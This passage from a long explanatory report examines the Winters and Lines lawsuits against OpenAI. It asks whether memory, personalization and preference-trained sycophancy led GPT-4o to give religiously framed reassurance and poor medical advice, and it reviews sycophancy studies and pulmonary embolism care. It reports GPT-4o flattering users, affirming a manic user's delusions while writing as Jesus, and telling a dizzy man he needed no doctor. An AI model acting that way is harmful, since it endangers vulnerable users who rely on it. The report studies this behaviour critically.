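|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the models, a short profile increased agreeableness far more than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalize mattered more than the information in the profile. GPT-4o judged the replies in this experiment but wrote none of them. The closest model to it in the table is probably GPT 4.1 Mini, which was already so agreeable that it could not become much more so.

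In a second experiment, the students rated explanations of political topics. The explanations moved toward a student's own views only when the model could infer those views, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. ChatGPT would have needed to infer little about Winters's religion, since he had told it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Meta, tested GPT-4o and 13 other models on 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with an invented person's doubtful claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile made little difference.

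All 14 models showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model Winters used. The increase was almost identical for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims, which suggests that models are no less susceptible to this pressure when the subject is serious.

Whether a long conversation made the models more agreeable depended on its content. One about math, science and coding lowered the rate of agreement by 1.45 points, while long personal conversations raised it by about 2 points, even when they belonged to a different invented person. The profile had less effect when it was farther from the question, adding 3.87 points rather than 6.97 when the technical conversation came between them. In a long conversation about Winters's symptoms, a profile at the top would probably have had less influence as the conversation went on, and his own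 recent messages would have mattered more.

The effects are modest for most models, and neither team singles out religious users in its main results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do label religious claims separately, because nobody can check them empirically. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, separates agreement about values from agreement about facts. Some of the replies to Winters would be hard to sort this way, because the line about God's design of his body was both a religious statement and medical reassurance.

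### Michael Lines

The lawyers who represent Winters also represent Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder. According to Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI*, Lines was not religious, but he began asking GPT-4o about scripture and Mormon teaching as he became manic. On March 1, 2025, he wrote that he believed he was the "son of man", a title of Jesus. GPT-4o suggested this might be a "divine calling" and later wrote to him as Jesus. When he said he wanted to "come home", it replied, "Then come." In late March he took an overdose that nearly killed him.

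GPT-4o used similar biblical material with both men. It reminded Lines that Jesus spent time alone in the wilderness and felt the weight of his mission in Gethsemane, the garden it probably also alluded to with Winters. When Lines worried that he was "in a crazy delusion", GPT-4o told him that doubt was "part of the journey". His doubt, like Winters's fear, was a useful warning that GPT-4o treated as a spiritual matter. In April, GPT-4o also answered a physical complaint from Lines in religious terms, telling him during an exchange about severe nerve pain that feeling things deeply was "proof of your divinity".

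This overlap makes Winters's stored profile look less important. GPT-4o apparently produced these comparisons readily for anyone who wrote to it in biblical terms. It was also writing to Lines as Jesus in March 2025, before OpenAI released chat-history reference to anyone. Lines's own messages, perhaps with some saved memories, were enough to produce a religious voice, though chat-history reference may have helped bring that voice into ChatGPT's answers to Winters's health questions.

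GPT-4o confirmed Lines's delusions about his own identity while playing a divine role. Winters, by contrast, held ordinary Christian beliefs, and in the quoted replies ChatGPT sounded like a fellow pastor rather than God. The danger for him was that he might put off seeing a doctor.

A safeguard for someone like Lines might therefore not protect someone like Winters. On October 30, 2025, Lines asked to speak with "the I AM", a biblical name for God, and GPT-4o replied that it couldn't "role-play or impersonate a divine being". A model could follow this rule and still tell a sick man that he had been "faithful in the recliner".

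### Engagement or imitation?

Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI designed memory to hold users' attention and that ChatGPT used the profile to keep Winters talking. The lawyers point out that memory was on by default and that ChatGPT kept offering him further plans. They also allege that OpenAI designed its early 2025 updates to detect and mirror a user's mood. They cite no source for this, and the same passage appears in the Lines complaint, where it describes a partly different set of updates.

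OpenAI says publicly that memory makes ChatGPT more useful. When the company launched the feature that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Neowin that he was excited about AI systems "that get to know you over your life". His remark is consistent with wanting to help users or wanting to retain them, since a product that knows its users well is both more useful and harder to leave.

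Imitation is a simpler explanation for the religious language. A model that receives text by and about a pastor tends to continue it in a way that suits a pastor. This explains why ChatGPT mixed neurology and scripture in its replies to Winters. It also explains why GPT-4o followed Lines when he began using religious language, which was new to him. OpenAI didn't need to intend any of this. The company could still have built memory to keep people using ChatGPT, even if the individual sentences were imitation.

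The profile can explain why the reassurance sounded religious, but not why Winters got reassurance instead of a warning. A sensible pastor who heard about weeks of unexplained dizziness would tell the man to see a doctor, and could say so in Christian language. Preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that people like, is a more likely explanation for the lack of a warning.

OpenAI could test much of this by rerunning Winters's messages through the version of GPT-4o he used. It would need the exact text the model received each time, and it would need to run each message several times because replies vary. It could then run the messages again without the profile and past chats. If the religious wording disappeared, memory had supplied it. If the wording stayed, Winters's own messages or the conversation around them were enough to produce it.

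*PersistBench* (2026) used a similar comparison on five models, with 200 queries designed to reveal sycophancy. Removing the memories reduced sycophancy substantially, but about 30% of the replies were still graded sycophantic. The true rate may be lower, because the model that graded the replies had access to the memories in both conditions and may have counted chance agreement as sycophancy.

In Winters's case, reviewers should score the religious wording and the medical advice separately, because a reply that doesn't mention God could be just as wrong about the groin tenderness. Another run with a secular man's profile would show whether the faith entries changed the medical advice or only its style.

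Outsiders can't properly determine how ChatGPT came to answer Winters in a pastor's language without the full chat log and the original model. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat that answers without using memory, but comparing its replies with personalized ones would test today's ChatGPT rather than the version Winters used. The company also warns that the sources ChatGPT lists under a personalized reply may not include everything that shaped it.

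A court would need OpenAI's internal records to determine why the company built memory the way it did, because a rerun would not show this. It would especially need records of what OpenAI measured when it tested the feature and whether the company cared more about better answers or longer use.

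## How far sycophancy explains the replies

Tech Justice Law argues that ChatGPT was sycophantic, writing that it offered Winters "only consistent emotional affirmation" and rarely resisted his thinking. But the lawyers also allege that when he wanted medical attention, ChatGPT told him he didn't need it. That reply would have resisted his thinking, unless he was hoping to hear it. Whether sycophancy explains the replies therefore depends on what Winters wanted to hear and which kind of sycophancy the lawyers mean.

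### Agreeing, giving way and affirming

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for at least three kinds of behavior. A model may agree with a false claim, such as a user's statement that Nice is the capital of France. It may abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Or it may affirm the user's choices, feelings or self-image. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this third kind social sycophancy.

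*ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of social sycophancy, uses the sociological idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to maintain in front of others. A reply is sycophantic if it protects that image when the user needs correcting, for example by praising a bad decision or accepting the user's framing of a question when that framing is the problem.

A model can show one kind of sycophancy without the others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement with false claims and flattery correspond to separate patterns in a model's internal activity, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken either one without affecting the other. The same models can also rank in opposite orders on different tests. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that Gemini was the most sycophantic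 model on a test of factual agreement and the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. Evidence that GPT-4o flattered people is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a false medical claim.

Social sycophancy is especially hard to identify because a model can contradict a user and still please him. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". Similarly, a man who says he is afraid of being seriously ill would probably be glad to hear that he is mistaken.

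### How preference training can reward all three

In the standard method of preference training, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A second model then learns to give each answer a score, *s*, that predicts their choices. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

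Suppose a man writes that he has had another dizzy spell. Answer A is that his readings look normal and the spells will pass with rest. Answer B is that nobody can find the cause from a chat and a doctor should examine him today. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The chance would be 50% if the scores were equal and 88% if A scored two points more than B.

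In training, the developer works backward from raters' choices to scores. If 73 out of 100 raters pick the reassuring answer, its score ends up about one point higher than the other answer's. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

The formula does not depend on what is wrong with the man. A rater sees two pieces of text, and users usually give a thumbs-up within minutes, long before they could find out whether the answer was right. People tend to like answers that share their false beliefs, concede to their objections, or approve of their choices. The score rewards whatever they liked, so the same training can produce all three kinds of sycophancy.

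Researchers suspected this well before Winters's dizzy spells began in June 2025. Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that training on human feedback can amplify sycophancy, according to *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four tasks. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, they concluded that it probably came from how developers train such models rather than from a quirk of one system.

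Preference training doesn't have to produce this result. Doctors acting as raters might choose answer B every time, and developers also use other scores. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the cautionary answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on user approval, while the reassuring answer scores 1 and 2. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the cautionary answer wins 1.6 to 1.2. If it counts for only 60%, the reassuring answer wins 1.4 to 1.2, even though the individual scores are the same.

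### The April 2025 update

Something like this happened to GPT-4o in 2025. On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update that made better use of user feedback and memory, among other changes, and added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

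OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease. Those reactions were a poor check for sycophancy, since people will say they like a model that tells them what they want to hear.

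By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's general instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI released its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that, as a result, GPT-4o had "skewed towards responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

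In this sentence, OpenAI was describing an update it had already withdrawn, but Winters's lawyers quote the sentence as an admission about GPT-4o in general. None of the exchanges dated by the lawyers took place while the update was live, so the update alone can't explain them. Those in June and July came five to eleven weeks after OpenAI withdrew it.

The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic to some degree. The company called it only "more balanced" and said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI was also testing new fixes, so the model Winters used in June may have differed from both April versions.

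A later comparison suggests that GPT-4o remained unusually ready to praise people. Klem and Peters describe an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and rated the intensity of overt praise or sycophancy out of 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. The comparison took place after the withdrawal, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Many of the scenarios were deliberately risky, though, so the scores may be higher than in ordinary chats.

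### Experiments with GPT-4o

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would accept a false medical premise. For each of 50 drugs, the researchers sent five models requests that treated the brand name and the generic name as different medicines. One such request might be to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. In earlier tests, the models had matched such names almost perfectly.

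GPT-4o still went along with all 50 requests. When the researchers told it that it could refuse, it refused 31. When they also prompted it to recall the facts about the drugs, it refused 47 and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug, which it already had the knowledge to recognize but had not used to question the request.

Winters's case is only partly similar. The researchers put a false premise in their requests, but in most of the quoted exchanges Winters asked a question and ChatGPT introduced one in its answer.

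Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) came closer to Winters's situation in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, first released in 2025. They took real chatbot conversations, rewrote the answers to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and used them to train five models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They then asked the models questions with known answers.

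Training the models to sound warm raised their error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical exam questions. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Training three of the models to sound cold barely changed their accuracy or improved it, so the warmth itself probably caused the extra errors.

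The warm models made more mistakes even when the user had expressed no opinion. A model with a comforting manner could therefore have misjudged Winters's dizziness without agreeing with any opinion of his. This finding is the best experimental reason to connect ChatGPT's tone with its bad medical advice. But the original GPT-4o in the experiment was already a friendly commercial chatbot, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much warmer, if at all, the June 2025 version was. The experiment also didn't test fear, only sadness, anger and happiness.

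Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorse what people do. Given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. In another set of messages, about actions such as deception, self-harm and irresponsible behavior, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments in which 2,405 people read or took part in exchanges about personal conflicts. Agreeable replies made people 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% to 28% less willing to make amends. Participants still rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. Preference training uses ratings of this kind as feedback.

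A friendlier style made no significant difference to how the replies affected people's judgment. Telling Winters in plain language that he was right to stay home might therefore have influenced him just as much, although the researchers didn't test religious wording. They also studied quarrels rather than illness, and asked about people's intentions rather than their actions. Of the three experiments, the closest to Winters's situation was a live chat in which participants discussed a real conflict of their own, and it produced the smallest effects. The study makes it plausible that ChatGPT's approval strengthened his decision, but it can't show by how much.

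### Are newer models better?

*The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. After each model ranked the likely diagnoses, a simulated patient insisted on a wrong one for three turns without adding new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the free models in ChatGPT and Claude in October 2026, did better than the rest. Even when the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, they adopted it only 16% and 11% of the time.

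The most persuasive simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of doctors dismissing his complaints. The models accepted his diagnosis in 43% of conversations on average. Winters also felt that doctors had dismissed him, but he doesn't use this to argue for a diagnosis in anything the lawyers quote.

The models also changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations when the patient expressed mild disagreement without suggesting an alternative. They changed it much less often when the patient only asked a clarifying question.

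Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found far lower rates than Manoranjan and colleagues did. They tested five models that anyone can download on 500 questions based on material from US government health websites. After a single objection, the models abandoned a correct answer for the user's false claim 7% of the time. They accepted the claim 2.5% of the time when it was in the opening question. Manoranjan and colleagues used harder cases and kept up the pressure for longer, which probably explains much of the difference.

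Most experiments on sycophancy test models through an API, a connection meant for programmers, rather than the apps the public uses. Klem and Peters compared the two using *ELEPHANT*'s questions about personal conflicts. ChatGPT-5.3 was socially sycophantic in 82% of cases in the app and 64% through the API. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their apps, while DeepSeek was less so. Klem and Peters acknowledge that some of these replies may simply have been tactful.

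Kirgis and colleagues found somewhat less overt praise from GPT-4o in ChatGPT than through the API, the connection programmers use. For that model, and at least on overt praise, the evidence suggests that laboratory experiments overstate how sycophantic ChatGPT was with Winters.

### Messages that fit

The July 14 exchange about rehabilitation fits sycophancy best. Winters showed his reluctance by writing that his wife "is going to make me go", and ChatGPT sided with him against her. The lawyers say that ChatGPT nudged him to avoid the program, but also that it was "indulging" him with a plan to recover at home. "Indulging" implies that he already wanted this, so the idea may well have been his.

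Sycophancy explains the praise for staying home nearly as well. When Winters mentioned his critics at church, ChatGPT called his decision to stay home brave. It also approved of his idea of withdrawing from other people and of his failure to explain his illness to his wife. In each exchange, he described something he was doing or wanted to do, and ChatGPT told him it was right or understandable, which is the behavior Cheng and colleagues measured.

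ChatGPT had itself advised Winters to stay home, so when it praised him for doing so, it was defending its own plan as well as his choice. A model with no tendency to flatter might also have defended the plan, but it would have had no reason to call him "incredibly brave".

ChatGPT's reply to the photograph from the bathroom floor is a less certain case of sycophancy. It told Winters how to get back to his recliner without asking whether he should go back. *ELEPHANT* would count this as accepting the user's framing, which models did in 90% of their responses. But Winters seems to have wanted help getting off the floor, not approval. GPT-4o's tendency to carry out requests without questioning them, which Chen and colleagues also observed, is enough to explain the reply.

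### Messages that don't fit

ChatGPT's diagnosis is much harder to explain as agreement, because Winters suggested Parkinson's disease and multiple system atrophy, and ChatGPT did not take up either. According to the lawyers, it brought up dysautonomia itself when he asked about medicines.

A doctor wrote in a hospital record that Winters's dysautonomia was "self-diagnosed from the internet". The doctor was probably counting ChatGPT as part of the internet, since Winters told his doctors that the chatbot was his main source of medical answers. If Winters had instead read about the condition and suggested it first, ChatGPT would have been agreeing with him.

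When Winters later asked ChatGPT to confirm that he had orthostatic hypertension, it agreed at once. He had got the term from ChatGPT, so its agreement with its own earlier answer does not look like sycophancy.

ChatGPT also held firm when he objected. When he pointed out its reversal on medication, it gave a reason why both pieces of advice had been correct instead of giving way and withdrawing one of them. He kept asking whether it was certain that he didn't need professional help. The lawyers say that he challenged it to explain why he shouldn't go to the hospital as his symptoms got worse, and that it kept telling him to stay home.

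This is the opposite of what usually happened in the experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues, where mild doubt was often enough to change a diagnosis. The comparison depends on how Winters worded his questions. "Are you certain?" can express doubt or simply ask for confirmation, and most of the nine models rarely changed a confident diagnosis when the patient only asked for clarification. A direct challenge about the hospital is harder to read as a request for confirmation.

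Experiments on pushback usually treat giving way as a failure because the model's first answer is right. Ping and colleagues discarded conversations in which a model's first answer was wrong before they tested whether it would give in. ChatGPT's first answer to Winters was wrong, so a chatbot that gave way more easily might have sent him to the hospital the first time he expressed doubt.

His case looks more like a wrong answer carried forward, which can happen without sycophancy. The dysautonomia diagnosis stayed in the conversation, and perhaps in memory, so later replies could build on it. ChatGPT called the tenderness in his groin "another minor piece of the long story", and it had supplied much of that story itself. Doctors make a similar mistake, called anchoring, when they fit later findings to a first impression, and they can do so without wanting to please the patient.

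People often use the word sycophancy both when a chatbot reinforces a user's false belief and when it introduces one. Manoranjan and colleagues begin their paper with Joe Riley, a leukemia patient who refused treatment and died after a chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication. They call this sycophancy because the chatbot reinforced Riley's beliefs, but by their own account it also persuaded him of the false diagnosis. In Riley's case, as in Winters's, it matters whether the idea came from the user or the chatbot.

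### What did Winters want to hear?

Winters was afraid of Parkinson's disease and kept asking whether he needed a doctor, but he also stayed home against his friends' advice and later resisted rehabilitation. He could easily have wanted both to know that he was safe and to avoid more appointments with doctors who might dismiss him. Reassurance from ChatGPT would have satisfied both wishes.

This means that even ChatGPT's defense of its diagnosis could be sycophantic. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes how a chatbot can soothe a patient's irrational fear, which accommodates the fear instead of helping the patient overcome it. Someone who repeatedly asks "Are you certain?" may want to hear yes each time. If Winters was asking for that reason, ChatGPT pleased him whenever it stood by its answer. His fear was not irrational, though, and the right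 response was an examination.

This reading is hard to test because almost any reply would fit it. If ChatGPT was sycophantic when it agreed with his reluctance, when it contradicted his fear and when it refused to give in to his doubts, only a warning could have counted as evidence against sycophancy. The explanation needs evidence of what he wanted that doesn't come from the replies. His message about rehabilitation provides it for July 14. For the earlier exchanges about the hospital, the lawyers themselves write of his "desire for seeking medical attention". If they are right, ChatGPT was telling him something he did not want to hear.

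ChatGPT most likely made a medical mistake in early June that had little to do with Winters's wishes, then based its later replies on it. Sycophancy made the mistake easier for him to accept, because ChatGPT praised him for following the plan and took his side when other people objected. Preference training may also have contributed to the mistake, since many people would rather have a definite diagnosis than hear that a chatbot can't tell. But that would be a habit ChatGPT had with everyone rather than a response to what Winters hoped to hear.

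OpenAI could test whether sycophancy or medical error better explains the replies by using the method of Manoranjan and colleagues, which keeps the symptoms the same and changes only what the patient says he believes. It could send Winters's symptoms from June and July to the GPT-4o version he used, once with no stated preference, once with a wish to go to the hospital and once with a wish to stay home. If the advice followed the stated wish, sycophancy would be the better explanation. If GPT-4o advised resting in the recliner all three times, medical error would be.

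## What the delay did to the illness

ChatGPT's advice could have hurt Winters in two ways. If small clots were already reaching his lungs in June 2025, the advice kept him away from doctors who might have found them. If his lungs were clear in June, the weeks in the recliner may have caused the clots. Tech Justice Law alleges both. It says his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause and small early clots were possible. When and how a doctor could have helped him depends on which happened.

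### From a leg vein to the heart

Blood clots when proteins in it form a mesh that traps blood cells. Clotting seals wounds, but it can also happen inside an uninjured vein, especially where blood moves slowly. When a person is upright, blood in the legs has to flow uphill to the heart. The calf muscles push it by squeezing the deep veins at each step, and valves stop it from flowing back. When someone hardly moves for days, blood lingers in the pockets behind these valves, where a clot can start and grow along the vein. Raising the legs in a recliner helps blood drain from them, but the calf muscles still do very little.

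The current American guideline, *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), lists immobility as a risk factor, along with recent surgery, injury, cancer, pregnancy and estrogen. A clot that breaks loose passes through the heart before it lodges in a lung artery, according to the American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026).

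The right ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood into the lungs, has a thin wall because it normally works at low pressure. If clots block much of the lungs' arteries, the pressure rises and the chamber stretches and weakens. Less blood then gets through the lungs to the left side of the heart, which supplies the rest of the body. Blood pressure can fall, and if too little blood reaches the brain, the person feels dizzy or faints. Winters's doctors found this stretching and weakening, called right ventricular strain, in his heart.

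A small clot may do none of this. The mildest of the guideline's five categories, A to E, is for people who have no symptoms and whose embolism is found on a scan done for another reason.

### Dizziness and a tender groin

The most common symptoms of a pulmonary embolism are shortness of breath and chest pain that sharpens with breathing. Fainting is less common. The complaint mentions neither breathlessness nor chest pain before July 13. According to the complaint, Winters was dizzy, sometimes even when lying down, and at his worst saw the room spin. Inner-ear disorders often cause spinning, and dizziness has many causes less dangerous than a clot. A doctor who saw Winters in early June might not have suspected an embolism.

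Doctors sometimes miss an embolism that begins this way. *Postmortem Demonstration of the Source of Pulmonary Thromboembolism* describes a 78-year-old man who had fainting attacks shortly after knee surgery. Doctors treated him for anemia and sent him home. About two weeks later he fainted again, became short of breath and died, and the autopsy showed massive clots in both lungs. But his recent surgery should have made a clot easier to suspect than it was in Winters.

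The groin tenderness was a more specific warning. The main vein of the leg passes through the groin, so a clot there can make the area sore. In one study that Creager and colleagues describe, 105 patients with an embolism had clots in the leg or pelvic veins on scans, and in 89 of them the clots were only in the thigh.

The lawyers write that the groin pain turned out to be "the onset of the pulmonary embolism". A blocked lung artery doesn't make the groin tender, so they presumably mean that a clot in a vein caused the tenderness and later broke loose. That is plausible, but they quote no doctor who said so and mention no examination or ultrasound of the leg. Winters had also had pelvic trouble for years, which could have caused the tenderness.

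ChatGPT chose that explanation, and doctors often make the same mistake. *Delayed Venous Thromboembolism Diagnosis and Mortality Risk* (Kang, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) studied patients whose clots were diagnosed within 30 days of a primary care visit for symptoms. In the delayed cases reviewed, clinicians were the most frequent cause of the delay, often because they attributed the symptoms to a condition the patient already had. A doctor examining Winters in person could at least have compared his legs and pressed along the vein.

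### Scoring Winters on July 13

Doctors who suspect an embolism often start with the Wells score, a bedside estimate of how likely it is. The table applies the guideline's version to what the lawyers allege about July 13.

| Item | Points | Winters |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a deep-vein clot, such as leg swelling or pain when pressed | 3 | Unknown; he reported groin tenderness |
| Embolism likelier than other diagnoses | 3 | The doctor's judgment |
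| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | Unknown; he had palpitations |
| Immobile for at least three days, or surgery in the past four weeks | 1.5 | Yes, mostly in a recliner for weeks |
| Earlier deep-vein clot or embolism | 1.5 | None alleged |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | None alleged |
| Cancer | 1 | None alleged |

Immobility alone gives him 1.5 points, a low probability because it is below 2. His own report of tenderness is not enough for the 3 points given for signs of a clot in the leg. If a doctor had examined him and found those signs, he would have had 4.5 points. That is a moderate probability on the three-level version of the score and "PE likely" on the two-level version, because it is above the cutoff of 4.

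A doctor who suspected an embolism would have ordered a test at either total. With a score as low as 1.5, doctors can skip testing only if the patient also meets every item on a separate list of rule-out criteria, including being under 50. Winters was 54. The next step would have been a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment released when clots break down. For patients over 50, the limit in micrograms per liter is ten times their age, so his was 540. A result below that would have effectively excluded an embolism, and a higher one would have led to a CT scan of the lung arteries.

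At a score of 4.5, a doctor using the two-level version would normally have gone straight to the scan. A doctor using the three-level version could have begun with the blood test if the estimated chance of an embolism was below 50%. A strict doctor might have given Winters no points for immobility because he was getting up to do exercises, but would still have had to test him because of his age.

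These totals leave out the doctor's judgment, which is worth as many points as the leg signs. Once Winters had chest pain and shortness of breath, a doctor who knew about the recliner might well have thought embolism the most likely diagnosis. That would have added 3 points, raising the lower total from 1.5 to 4.5 and the higher one from 4.5 to 7.5. A pulse above 100 would have raised them further, to 6 and 9.

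The score helps only once someone suspects an embolism, and fewer than 10% of patients evaluated for one have it. Before the chest pain began, a doctor who heard about a tender groin after weeks in a chair would more naturally have suspected a clot in the leg and ordered an ultrasound. Finding the clot while it was still in the leg would have been even better, because doctors treat leg clots with the same drugs as embolisms.

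### Treatment and survival

Those drugs are anticoagulants, which stop clots from growing and new ones from forming while the body slowly dissolves the existing clots. Most patients can take them as pills, for at least three to six months. In the most severe cases, doctors can also dissolve the clot with other drugs, draw it out through a catheter or remove it surgically.

The best-known evidence that anticoagulants save lives comes from a very small trial published in 1960. Researchers randomly assigned 35 patients to receive anticoagulants or not. Five of the untreated patients died, and none of the treated ones did. Later observational studies also found more deaths without treatment, and a doctor today could hardly justify withholding it to measure the effect more precisely.

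Most patients survive with treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports death rates within three months of below 5% in randomized trials, 5% to 10% in studies of diagnosis and about 15% in most registries. Trials tend to leave out the sickest patients, so the registry figure is probably closer to the death rate in ordinary hospitals.

How quickly treatment starts seems to matter once a patient reaches the hospital. *The Effect of Early Anticoagulation Therapy in Acute Pulmonary Embolism* compared 192 emergency patients who got anticoagulants early with 153 who got them later. About 7% of the early group died in the hospital, compared with 11.9% of all the patients, which implies a death rate of about 18% in the delayed group. Signs of strain on the right ventricle were also less common in the early group (22% compared with 33%). The study used existing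 records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Winters's alleged delay was much longer and came before he reached a hospital. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic delay in pulmonary embolism* (van Maanen, Trinks-Roerdink and colleagues, 2022) combined 12 studies and found an average of 6.3 days between first symptoms and diagnosis. Between 18% and 38% of patients waited more than a week. If Winters's first dizzy spell was caused by an embolism, he waited 39 days. In the three reviewed studies that counted waits of over a month, 1%, 4% and 6% of patients had waited that long, so such a delay would be unusual, but doctors do see it.

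Studies have had conflicting results on whether these longer delays kill people. Kang and colleagues followed 3,525 patients with clots in the veins or lungs at two American health systems. At the larger one, 2.5% of those diagnosed within 24 hours of the visit died in the next 30 days, compared with 8.3% of those diagnosed later. At the smaller one, the figures were 4.7% and 6.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

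Xiong, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal threshold of time interval from symptom onset to diagnosis*, found the reverse among 1,878 patients with an embolism. Of those diagnosed within a day of their first symptoms, 7.6% died of the embolism within three months, compared with 1.8% of those diagnosed later. The early group died more often because they were much sicker to begin with (21% were in shock, compared with 3% of the others), which is also why they went to the hospital sooner and doctors worked faster. The study also couldn't include people who died at home without a diagnosis, for whom the delay mattered most.

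The percentages in these studies don't give Winters's own risk from waiting, but the severity index that doctors use after diagnosis gives a rough idea of what he stood to gain from an earlier one. The index starts with the patient's age and adds 10 points for men. Winters would have scored 64, in the lowest of five risk classes, if his pulse, blood pressure, breathing, temperature and oxygen were normal and he had no cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Doctors can treat many such patients at home, and Creager and colleagues cite an analysis in which 0.3% of patients treated as outpatients died within 30 days. On July 13 he was slipping in and out of consciousness. An altered mental state adds 60 points, which would have raised his score to at least 124, in the second-highest class.

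### What the hospital found

The lawyers write in the complaint that doctors diagnosed a massive embolism with right ventricular strain and deduced that it had developed from a lack of movement. Elsewhere they write that the doctors said immobility "likely" caused it, which is more believable because doctors can rarely prove why a particular clot formed. Both versions are the lawyers' paraphrases. FindLaw, a legal information site, reports that one doctor allegedly blamed ChatGPT's advice for making things worse, but in the complaint the doctors blame immobility and don't say who recommended it.

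The lawyers may be using "massive" just to describe the size of the clots, which they also call massive. In an older American classification, a pulmonary embolism was "massive" if the patient's blood pressure stayed very low for more than 15 minutes or if the patient needed drugs to support the heart. It was "submassive" if the right ventricle was strained but blood pressure was adequate. The lawyers don't give Winters's blood pressure. He lost consciousness and was treated in intensive care, so he was almost certainly in serious danger.

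They do quote the notes on dysautonomia. The doctor who called the condition self-diagnosed also wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia". Another note lists dysautonomia and POTS, a related condition in which the pulse races on standing, as "less likely a diagnosis", which casts doubt on them without ruling them out.

ChatGPT's diagnosis had some basis. Blitshteyn (2025), in *Dysautonomia*, lists dizziness on standing, palpitations and fatigue among the condition's typical features. But she treats them as a reason to investigate, with a ten-minute standing test or a tilt-table test. The lawyers mention neither test. On June 10 Winters could not have stood long enough to complete the standing test.

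The label "dysautonomia" can also hide another problem. Chopra (2026), in *Postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome*, argues that people often use the term loosely for a racing pulse on standing, even though healthy nerves may be compensating for too little blood returning to the heart. This is a hypothesis about POTS, not clots, but an embolism also reduces the blood reaching the left side of the heart, so it could cause a similar response in a man whose nerves were working normally.

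Winters's occupational therapists noted that he had used ChatGPT, described its information as "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete" and wrote that he should use trustworthy sources in future. They probably relied on what he told them, and they were not investigating the cause of the embolism. Their note is useful mainly for its timing. If they wrote it during his rehabilitation in 2025, as the lawyers' account suggests, he was telling clinicians about ChatGPT long before he sued.

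His doctors also recommended a psychiatric consultation because of the severity of the crisis and his "debilitating symptoms". For several weeks he needed his family's help to stand, walk, eat and dress. Some of his weakness may have come from the weeks in the recliner rather than the embolism, because muscles waste quickly without use.

### Small clots in June

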